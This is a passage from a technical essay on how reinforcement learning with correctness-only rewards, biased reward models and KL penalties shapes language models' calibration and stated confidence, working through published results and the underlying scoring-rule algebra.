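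A little arithmetic suggests that it really did so. Its AUROC was at chance, so suppose that the trained model was right 63% of the time at every level of confidence q. Its ECE on HotpotQA is then the average distance between q and 0.63, which must be 0.37. Its Brier score is

0.63 × 0.37 + mean of (q − 0.63)² = 0.233 + mean of (q − 0.63)².

For this to equal 0.37, the mean squared distance must be 0.137, which is also 0.37². The mean of the squared distances equals the square of the mean distance only if all the distances are the same. Every q must therefore be 0.37 away from 0.63, which makes it either 1.00 or 0.26. Damani and colleagues describe the model as overconfident, so q must be 1.00.

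The published figures are rounded, and an AUROC of 0.50 doesn't guarantee the same hit rate at every confidence level, so the model's stated confidence may sometimes have been lower. But it must almost always have been near 100%.

We can estimate the pretrained model's mean confidence in a similar way. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other tasks. After RLVR, the same sum is about 100% for both, so by this estimate RLVR raised confidence by about 7 points. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by more than that, 23 points, but increased on the other tasks because accuracy rose by less than a point.

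The lower ECE on HotpotQA therefore came entirely from better answers. With its old accuracy and new confidence, the model's ECE would have risen from 0.53 to about 0.60. A parallel run on mathematics problems had a similar result. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

A model that knows very little can also have a low ECE. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* trained a model on a calibration objective alone, and the model drifted towards random guessing. Its ECE was almost zero and its accuracy was 25%, which is chance with four options.

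The HotpotQA comparison provides only limited evidence about damage from RLVR. The pretrained model's stated confidence already barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54, so RLVR could do little further damage to that ability. The training also never required the model to state a confidence, so its near-certainty was a side effect of training on something else, and no reward directly taught it to write "100%".

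Damani and colleagues tested whether the trained model would be better calibrated if the prompt required it to think about its uncertainty first. Its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tasks, so most of the overconfidence remained.

### A longer look at one GRPO run

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. The model's mean confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model had already gone through post-training, so the 0.88 is not a pretrained model's confidence, and the rise shows only the effect of additional reinforcement learning.

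Because ECE can fall just from better accuracy, the paper also reports a "positive calibration error" (PCE), which is computed only from the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| | Answer probability: before | Answer probability: after | Stated confidence: before | Stated confidence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
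| **ECE** | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| **PCE** | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| **AUROC** | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both answer probability and stated confidence. The error from overconfident bins fell for stated confidence but rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for answer probability. Accuracy rose by 11 points, while the ECE of stated confidence fell by only 6. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have risen by about 5 points. AUROC fell for both measures and ended close to chance for stated confidence.

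The levels reported in this study are less reliable than the direction of change. PCE could never exceed ECE under the formula Ma and colleagues print, but it often does in their results. They may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. The confidence of 0.98 doesn't fit the table either. With an accuracy of 60.4%, it would imply an ECE of at least 0.376, well above the 0.248 they report, so it must come from other questions or another way of computing confidence. In the text, they also attribute the rise in PCE to a single competition, AIME 2024, for which their results table lists a rise from 0.431 to 0.505. The direction is the same in each case.

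The fall in AUROC agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they compared attempts at the same mathematics question. But when Ma and colleagues trained the same model on code, AUROC rose on all three of their coding benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. Correctness-only training can therefore make a model's confidence a better guide to its errors on some tasks, so the loss of discrimination is not a general rule. The evidence is also limited because the detailed before-and-after figures come from Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

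### Stated confidence in 2026 models

Reinforcement learning does not always make self-assessment worse, since the most heavily trained models are not the worst at it. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gave a hint of this in its results on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

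ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 more recent models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required mental simulation of physical events or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%.

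The best scores reflect higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Its Brier score would have been 0.173 if it had given every answer 100% confidence, as the RLVR model did, and 0.143 if it had given every answer 82.7%. It scored 0.103, which is only possible if its confidence varied in this way. Part of this was probably easy, since the unknowable questions are recognisable.

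A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105 and an accuracy of 70.5%. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.208, so varying their confidence cut the volunteer's score by about half. Gemini's score was a little over a quarter lower than what it would have scored by always stating its own accuracy. By this comparison, the volunteer was better than Gemini at judging their own answers, although their Brier scores were almost equal. One volunteer is too few to generalize from.

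Newer models did not consistently do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score (0.367), behind models from Google's previous generation. Size mattered more than release date, as the larger model in a family scored better than the smaller one from the same generation. Among versions of GPT-5, medium and high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) beat low effort (0.141). Not every model was overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

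Other tests also find large differences in calibration between models of similar ability. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) includes a chart-reading quiz on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, almost exactly right, while Fable 5's was too low at 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% on average but was right only 84.3% of the time. Close agreement on such an easy quiz may mean little, because a model that always stated near-certainty would also look calibrated. On a harder task, searching a folder of financial documents, Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The quiz had only 34 distinct questions and the document task 41, and some conclusions about the document task depended on how the grader judged answers.

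Calibration is much worse on some tasks that call for human judgement. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested models on labelling texts for qualities such as humour and emotional tone. On two of the datasets, the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had ECEs between 0.27 and 0.62. A correction fitted to labelled examples removed most of the overconfidence, reducing the ECEs to 0.03 or less. On the humour dataset, however, the corrected Brier scores were about 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 that results from stating 50% every time, so the corrected confidence still did little to distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

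There is some evidence that newer models do better on a related measure. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give verdicts more consistent with their own stated confidence than their predecessors did. This measures agreement between two outputs of the same model, which can agree even when the verdict is wrong.

The best recent models can therefore state useful confidence on some tasks, but a newer model won't necessarily do so. These tests also don't show how reinforcement learning affected calibration, because outside researchers generally have access only to the finished commercial models and can't repeat OpenAI's comparison with the pretrained version. A well-calibrated model may have kept its calibration through reinforcement learning, or it may have lost it and regained it through further training.

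## What the reward pays for stated confidence

After RLVR, the model that Damani and colleagues trained reported near-certainty about almost everything, although none of its rewards had depended on the confidence it reported. A grader can issue millions of rewards that carry no information about how confident a model should be, or that favour sounding sure. A little algebra shows what a model can learn from such rewards and why adding more of them makes so little difference.

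### A reward that is the same for every report

Suppose that a model answers a question, has probability p of being right, and then states a confidence c. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe rewards for this task with two functions: f(c) is the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is

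p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c).

With a correctness-only reward, f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0 for every c, so the expected reward is p regardless of the stated confidence c. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 whether it reports 60%, 100% or 5% confidence.

Tan and colleagues measure the penalty for reporting a confidence c instead of the true probability p as the expected reward for reporting p minus the expected reward for reporting c. If the reward is the negative Brier score, this penalty is (c − p)². If the reward depends only on correctness, the penalty is always zero, so every report is equally good, including the true probability. They place this correctness-only reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum, as the limit of rewards that penalize overconfidence less and less, but by their own definition it has no bias towards overconfidence.

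Expected reward is an average, but GRPO trains on individual attempts, reinforcing or discouraging a closing "95% sure" along with the rest of the attempt. Even so, the updates to the report do not, on average, teach a model to write "95% sure" after right answers and something lower after wrong ones.

To see why, let a stand for the reasoning and answer, and π(c | a) for the probability that the model then reports c. The update to the report is A · ∇log π(c | a), where A is the attempt's advantage and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The checker looks only at answers, so A does not depend on c. Averaging over the reports that the model might write after answer a gives

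Σ_c π(c | a) · A · ∇log π(c | a) = A · Σ_c ∇π(c | a) = A · ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π · ∇log π = ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible reports sum to 1 for any parameter values.

For example, suppose that after a certain right answer, with an advantage of +1.73, the model writes "95%" four times in five and "60%" otherwise. In the simplest case, each report has its own adjustable score, which determines its probability. Each time the model writes "95%", the update raises the score of "95%" by 1.73 × 0.2 = 0.35 (times the learning rate), and each time it writes "60%", the update lowers that score by 1.73 × 0.8 = 1.38. The increases are four times as frequent as the decreases and a quarter of the size, so they cancel on average. After a wrong answer, the signs reverse and the changes still cancel.

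The derivation applies to the plain update, which practical algorithms modify slightly. They limit the size of each step, and some divide an attempt's update by the attempt's length, which favours short reports after right answers and long ones after wrong answers. Neither adjustment depends on whether the report is accurate.

### What can still move the report

The stated confidence of real models does change during such training. One cause is sampling noise, because the updates cancel only on average. In a given batch, the model may happen to write "95%" unusually often after right answers, which shifts its reports slightly toward that number. These shifts have no preferred direction, but they become small once one number has nearly all the probability, so a model that drifts to one number may stay there for a long time. Noise could therefore make reports more uniform, but it can't explain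 why they end up near 100% instead of 50%. Larger batches reduce the noise, which makes reports more stable but no more accurate.

A second cause is that the same parameters produce the reasoning, the answer and the stated confidence. An update that makes right answers more probable can also change the stated confidence, in a direction the reward doesn't control. The rise in stated confidence in Damani and colleagues' RLVR runs was a side effect of this kind.

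A correctness-only reward gives no incentive to change the confidence a model states for a given answer. Some developers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. With the usual form of this penalty, the best possible policy changes how often the model gives each answer but keeps the original π(c | a), the probability of stating confidence c given answer a. If training also changes π(c | a), that change comes from the limits of optimising one shared network.

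Training can also make confident wording more common inside the reasoning, because that wording comes before the answer. Suppose that halfway through a solution, a model continues with "clearly" half the time and "let me check" the other half. If checking sometimes makes it run out of space, it might finish correctly in 60% of the attempts with "clearly" and 40% of those with "let me check". The average reward is then 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so "clearly" has an average advantage of +0.2 and "let me check" has an average advantage of −0.2. The model learns to write "clearly" more often because correct answers follow it more often. Confident wording can also become more common simply because successful reasoning contains it. After such reasoning, the model may well report higher confidence in its answer, though this is an inference from how the algorithm works and not a measured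 result.

The order in which a model states its confidence and its answer also matters, because a confidence stated first can influence the answer. If the model answers better after writing "90%" than after writing "50%", the reward will reinforce writing "90%", whether or not the model is then right 90% of the time.

None of these effects moves reported confidence towards p. We might expect a model trained this way to keep a habitual level of confidence that depends little on the particular answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six frontier models misjudge authors' ages, found roughly this pattern. In five of the six, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers, while average confidence differed widely and consistently between models. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because we don't know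 which rewards the models' developers used.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also cites a 2026 paper by Xie and others (not the earlier one on adaptive temperature) for the broader claim that supervised fine-tuning tends towards calibrated confidence. By the same account, GRPO, DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF) cause overconfidence through "reward exploitation". The claim about supervised training makes sense, because it maximises the log-probability of the observed text, and the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. But a model can't exploit a correctness-only reward by reporting high confidence, because its stated confidence doesn't affect that reward. The phrase fits reward models better, because they may give a higher reward for one stated confidence than for another.

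### Reward models that favour high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models do this. They first compared stated confidence before and after preference training, which Tian and colleagues had not done. They took two openly available pairs of models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, and asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer to a set of common-sense questions. The ratings were spread over a range of values before the training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

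Their main test used RewardBench, a dataset in which every prompt comes with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and attached a random number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. One item, for instance, was a rejected answer about how to detail a car, followed by "Confidence: 2". They then compared the scores that a reward model gave in four situations:

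- the original chosen and rejected responses, with no confidence attached
- the chosen response with low confidence against the rejected response with high confidence
- the chosen response with high confidence against the same response with low confidence
- the rejected response with high confidence against the same response with low confidence.

They did this with the reward model ArmoRM and a DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score for every response. Both usually scored the chosen response higher when no confidence was attached. When the chosen response carried low confidence and the rejected one high confidence, they scored the rejected response higher much more often. When the responses were identical, both gave the higher score to the version with high confidence, even if the response was a rejected one.

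The most informative comparison is between identical rejected responses that differ only in their stated confidence, because a bad answer should not receive a higher reward for stating a higher number. But a rejected response is just one that a person or automated judge liked less, so it may not be false. Preference data also rarely contain numerical confidence, so the reward models had little training on the kind of text they were scoring.

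### What PPO did with that preference

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. In an ordinary PPO run, no prompt asked the model to state its confidence. In a control run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and an ordinary reward model scored the whole response, including the confidence number. The other two runs used corrections.

The correction they call PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes each chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, attaches random high (h) and low (l) confidence to both, and fine-tunes the reward model R to minimise

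−log σ(R(y⁺, h) − R(y⁺, l)) − log σ(R(y⁻, l) − R(y⁻, h)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence s (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) from the response, obtains the score r of what remains, and compares r with a running average m of past scores. The reward is then

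r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

If the average score is 1 and a response scores 3, stating full confidence raises the reward to 5 and stating zero confidence lowers it to 1. If the response scores −1, full confidence lowers the reward to −3 and zero confidence raises it to 1. These adjustments don't require anyone to label answers as correct.

The table shows unweighted averages of the published results for Llama3-8B on six question sets that it answered without writing out any reasoning. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, as in the earlier estimate for the RLVR model.

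| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before RLHF** | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 94% |
| **PPO, confidence never requested** | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 95% |
| **PPO, ordinary reward model scores confidence** | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 99.7% |
| **PPO-M** | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 92% |
| **PPO-C** | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 87% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their figures for Llama3-8B don't support this. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (six question sets, each with and without written reasoning). Accuracy mostly rose, which lowers ECE by itself, and the estimated mean confidence in the table rose by only about a point. The claim holds better for Mistral-7B, whose ECE rose on five of the six sets when it answered without written reasoning.

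In the control run, once the biased reward model was scoring confidence reports, Llama3-8B claimed near-certainty on all six sets, and its AUROC fell almost to chance. On grade-school mathematics problems without written reasoning, it was right 10% of the time, while its estimated mean confidence was 100%. In this one comparison, having the reward model score confidence made the model's reports worse.

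Mistral-7B rose much less in the control run, from an estimated 95% before RLHF to 97%. Its training used a learning rate one fifth as large and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it may have had less opportunity to learn the same preference. But it also had a different reward model, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Both corrections reduced ECE without much loss of accuracy, and scores on two tests of general conversational ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the corrected Llama models were still overconfident by about 33 points with PPO-C and 37 with PPO-M. Average AUROC hardly changed, so the models had mainly become less confident on right and wrong answers alike.

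The form of the corrections may be partly responsible. The PPO-C reward is linear in s, so the best report is full confidence when the model's expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below. If the expected score equals the average, all reports are equally good, so a moderate report is never the single best choice. PPO-M trains the reward model only to score high confidence above low confidence on good responses and below it on bad ones, which doesn't specify how to score a 7 against an 8. With more training, either method might push reports towards the extremes.

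A version of PPO-M for DPO models did improve discrimination in some tests. When Mistral-7B reasoned through the grade-school problems, this version raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72 and cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.19, compared with ordinary DPO. Training on preference data can therefore teach a model which of its responses deserve high confidence, though the size of the benefit varies with the method and the task.

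### Recent reward models and hedged answers

More recent reward models still show this preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. The paper expressed uncertainty in words instead of numbers, comparing a plain answer with one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer.

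The table gives results for the Skywork model and one from the Allen Institute for AI on four question sets: school mathematics, MMLU, PlausibleQA (general knowledge with believable wrong options) and BigBench tasks.

| How often the reward model preferred … | Mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork:** hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
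| **Skywork:** hedged right answer to plain wrong answer | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |
| **Allen Institute:** hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| **Allen Institute:** hedged right answer to plain wrong answer | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% |

On three of the four sets, the Skywork model preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged right one more often than not. Hedging the right answer made the five reward models pick it less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The Allen Institute model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it usually preferred a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without one.

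Newer reward models did not have less of this bias. The oldest of the five had the smallest penalty for hedging, 9.4 points, compared with 22.6 to 30.6 for the others. But it was also poor at evaluating answers in general, so all its preferences may have been weak.

Fein and colleagues also attached low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how strongly the level each reward model preferred correlated with correctness. The correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork model in the table and close to zero for the oldest model. Some reward models therefore do favour high confidence more when the answer is right, but not by enough for them to judge confidence reliably.

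The bias against hedging was easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it. The average penalty for hedging was then between −3.6 and 1.8 points for all five reward models, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a language model with a corrected reward model, so the effect on stated confidence is unknown.

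These experiments tested reward models, and it is less clear where the bias comes from. It may reflect the human bias against uncertainty that Steyvers and Peters suspect. Or confident wording may have accompanied better responses in the preference data, and the reward models may have learned to treat it as a sign of quality. If people do rate hedged answers lower, reward models trained on more of their judgements would only reproduce that preference more accurately.

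Reward models cannot be the only source of overconfidence, since Llama3-8B already stated about 94% confidence before any RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) identify another source in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six open models MMLU questions, each with a possible answer presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The experiment covered all four options for each question, so many of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen.

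### The best report under a biased reward

One formula covers both the indifferent reward and the biased one. Let the expected reward for stated confidence be

−w(c − p)² + bc.

The number w measures how strongly the reward penalises distance from the true probability, and b measures how much it favours high confidence regardless of the truth. Setting the derivative −2w(c − p) + b to zero gives the best report,

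c* = p + b/(2w),

or 1 if this exceeds 1. With w = 1 and b = 0.2, the best report is p + 0.1, so a model that is right 60% of the time does best by claiming 70%. With w = 0 and any positive b, however small, the best report is 1. With w = 0 and b = 0, which is the correctness-only reward, all reports are equally good.

The ratio of b to w also affects discrimination, which is how well confidence separates likely successes from likely failures. When the ratio is small, every report rises by the same amount and only those near the top reach the maximum of 1, so confidence still separates the two. When b is at least 2w, the best report is 1 for every answer and the separation disappears. Llama3-8B came close to this in the control run, with confidence near 100% and an AUROC near 0.5. The formula is a simplification, because real reward models need not respond linearly to confidence, and training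 usually stops before reaching the optimum.

The report that maximizes the reward, c*, doesn't depend on the number of episodes. More episodes help training find c*, but they don't move c* towards p. If b is positive, more episodes can even make calibration worse, because a small bias is easier to detect over many attempts than over a few.

Suppose that w = 0 and b = 0.02, so that reporting 90% instead of 60% raises the average reward by 0.006, and that rewards vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 attempts at each report, the difference in average reward has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large for the bias to be detectable. With 500,000 attempts at each, the standard error is 0.001 and the advantage of the higher report is clear. The same noise affects gradient updates, although they don't compare averages directly.

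### Penalties for guessing

Correctness rewards can arguably still teach a model about confidence if the grader penalises wrong answers or gives credit for "I don't know", because the model then needs some idea of its chances in order to decide whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for such scoring. It reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

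Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so abstaining never scores better on average than guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth allowed partial credit, but its rubric might still score an abstention below a fair answer containing errors.

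A correctness-only reward therefore doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, but it discourages withholding an answer. "It's probably March, but I'm only 10% sure" scores the same as a confident "March", while "I don't know" scores nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for abstaining. Answering is then worthwhile if

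p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9 points. Credit for abstaining works in the same way: if a right answer earns 1, an abstention r and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when p > r.

If developers used such scores as training rewards, the reward would depend on p through the model's decision to answer. With a single threshold, that decision depends only on whether p is above or below t. At t = 0.5, a model should answer whether its chance of being right is 55% or 99%, and the reward still would not depend on any confidence it states. The model could learn exactly when to abstain and still claim to be "100% sure" of every answer it gives.

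When the threshold t varies from question to question, the model needs to know more: it has to know where p lies on the whole scale to choose well at every t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Their evidence consists of proofs and the survey of benchmarks. Their proposal is about how to evaluate models, and they did not train a model this way.

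Tan and colleagues show what happens when the thresholds are combined. Let the model state c once, and treat this as a decision to answer at every threshold below c and to abstain at every threshold above it. If w(t) now stands for the weight given to threshold t, the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

If every threshold has positive weight, the expected total is highest only at c = p. For example, w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², so the total is 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier score. The reply therefore fully succeeds only when the penalties cover the whole range of thresholds, and combining them this way gives a reward that scores the stated confidence itself.

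## What reward maximisation does to answer probabilities

A correctness-only reward doesn't favour any particular stated confidence, but it does change answer probabilities, because training makes rewarded answers more probable. Pretraining adjusts the same probabilities with even more feedback, and it left GPT-4's probabilities almost perfectly calibrated on exam questions. The two kinds of training use outcomes to score a model in different ways, and the probabilities that score best under one do not score best under the other.

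### Log loss in pretraining

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This log loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that in a certain kind of context the next token is A with probability p and B otherwise, and that the model gives A probability q. The expected loss is

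−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

whose derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The minimum lies at q = p, so the best prediction is the true frequency.

Training adjusts q through the log-odds z = log(q / (1 − q)). The update to z after one token is proportional to x − q, where x is 1 if A came next and 0 if it didn't. Kadane and Lichtenstein's result about calibrated assessors concerns sums of these differences. If a model gives 80% to many predictions and only 60% of them come true, the differences add up to a negative number, and the updates push those predictions down until the sum is zero. People who see outcomes one at a time rarely add up these differences, but pretraining does so by accumulating updates.

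This explains calibration on single tokens, which is enough for multiple-choice questions. Calibration on open-ended questions is harder to explain, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes an explanation of how calibration could extend to meanings. It measures confidence as the share of sampled responses that give the most common answer, whatever their wording.

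The argument starts from a theorem that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain type would lower its log loss. For example, if a model's answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making every wording of such answers a little less probable. The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any improvement of this type that is easy for the model to learn. But a model produces text token by token, so to make the adjustment it needs some information, before its first word, about how likely it is to end up giving each answer. The paper proves that a small addition to the model could make the adjustment if this information were available, but not that training would find this addition.

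The theory therefore predicts calibrated answers under these conditions:

- the model's training used log loss
- the questions resemble the text it learned from
- the model's distribution over its own answers is easy to predict from the question alone.

The last condition usually fails when a model reasons step by step, because the final answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written. The second condition rules out some question sets, such as TruthfulQA, because a model that matches the frequencies in human writing will give a common misconception a high probability.

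The paper tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four question sets, two on mathematics and two on general knowledge. Nearly all pretrained models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. In a further test on grade-school mathematics, small LoRA adapters learned to predict a pretrained model's answers from the question. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

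Training with log loss does not guarantee calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning, which also uses log loss, left several openly available models overconfident on MMLU. This effect varies, as the tuned Mistral model in *Trained on Tokens* stayed better calibrated than its DPO version. Log loss rewards matching the frequencies in the tuning examples, and a modest set of example answers may be a poor guide to exam questions.

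Training repeatedly on the same data can also make a model overconfident. *Trained on Tokens* points out that developers of language models usually stop pretraining before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, whereas people who train image classifiers often continue as long as classification improves. Some of those classifiers become severely overconfident. The same effect may explain why longer instruction tuning harmed calibration more in Zhu and colleagues' runs.

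### The best policy under a reward

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models lose calibration after pretraining largely because developers optimise accuracy and generally don't measure calibration. Measuring it would expose the problem but wouldn't change which probabilities the reward favours.

Take an outcome that is truly random, with A occurring 60% of the time and B 40%. The model answers A with probability q and gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the outcome. Its expected reward is

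0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

| Probability on A | 50% | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected log loss (lower is better)** | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.85 | infinite |
| **Expected reward (higher is better)** | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.598 | 0.60 |

Log loss is lowest when the model gives the answer a probability q of 60%, its true frequency, but expected reward keeps rising until q reaches 100%. In a plain policy-gradient update, the average gradient on the log-odds is 0.2q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 1 but stays positive. More episodes therefore take the model further from the true frequency. The resulting policy is right for a player who has to pick an answer and wants to be correct as often as possible, but its probabilities no longer reflect the 60% frequency.

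Few training questions have random outcomes, but the example also applies when a model doesn't know the answer. If a model can't tell a thousand questions apart, and A is the right answer to 600 of them, it gets the same rewards as if the outcome were random.

The result holds for any number of possible responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that pure reward maximisation puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward or, if several tie, only on those. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response.

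Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim about RLVR. Their mode-collapse proposition is that, without a term in the objective that rewards variety, every optimal policy gives probability 1 to a single correct response. Expected accuracy is linear in the response probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has all the probability.

The proposition is wrong as stated, because a linear function can also reach its maximum along a whole edge or face, and they accept in their appendix that any mixture of correct responses does equally well. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the same point, that with a reward of 0 or 1, infinitely many policies are optimal and expected reward does not distinguish between them.

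The difference matters less for calibration than it might seem. A mathematics problem usually has one right final answer, which many different solutions reach. A policy that spreads all its probability over those solutions still puts 100% on that answer. When the outcome is uncertain, as in the 60/40 example, only one answer is best, so the probability collapses onto it.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

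The penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains this tendency. It is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, the objective for each prompt is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the expected reward for response y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

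r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

Each response's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and all of them are then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the model starts out calibrated on the random outcome, with 60% on A, and β = 0.1. The expected rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the odds on A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(0.2/0.1) = 1.5 × 7.39 ≈ 11.1. The model now puts about 92% on A, although A still occurs 60% of the time.

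The next table gives the result for other outcomes and penalties. In every row the model starts out calibrated.

| True and starting probability of A | After training, β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 77% | 90% |
| 60% | 69% | 92% | 98.8% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| 80% | 93% | 99.94% | above 99.99% |
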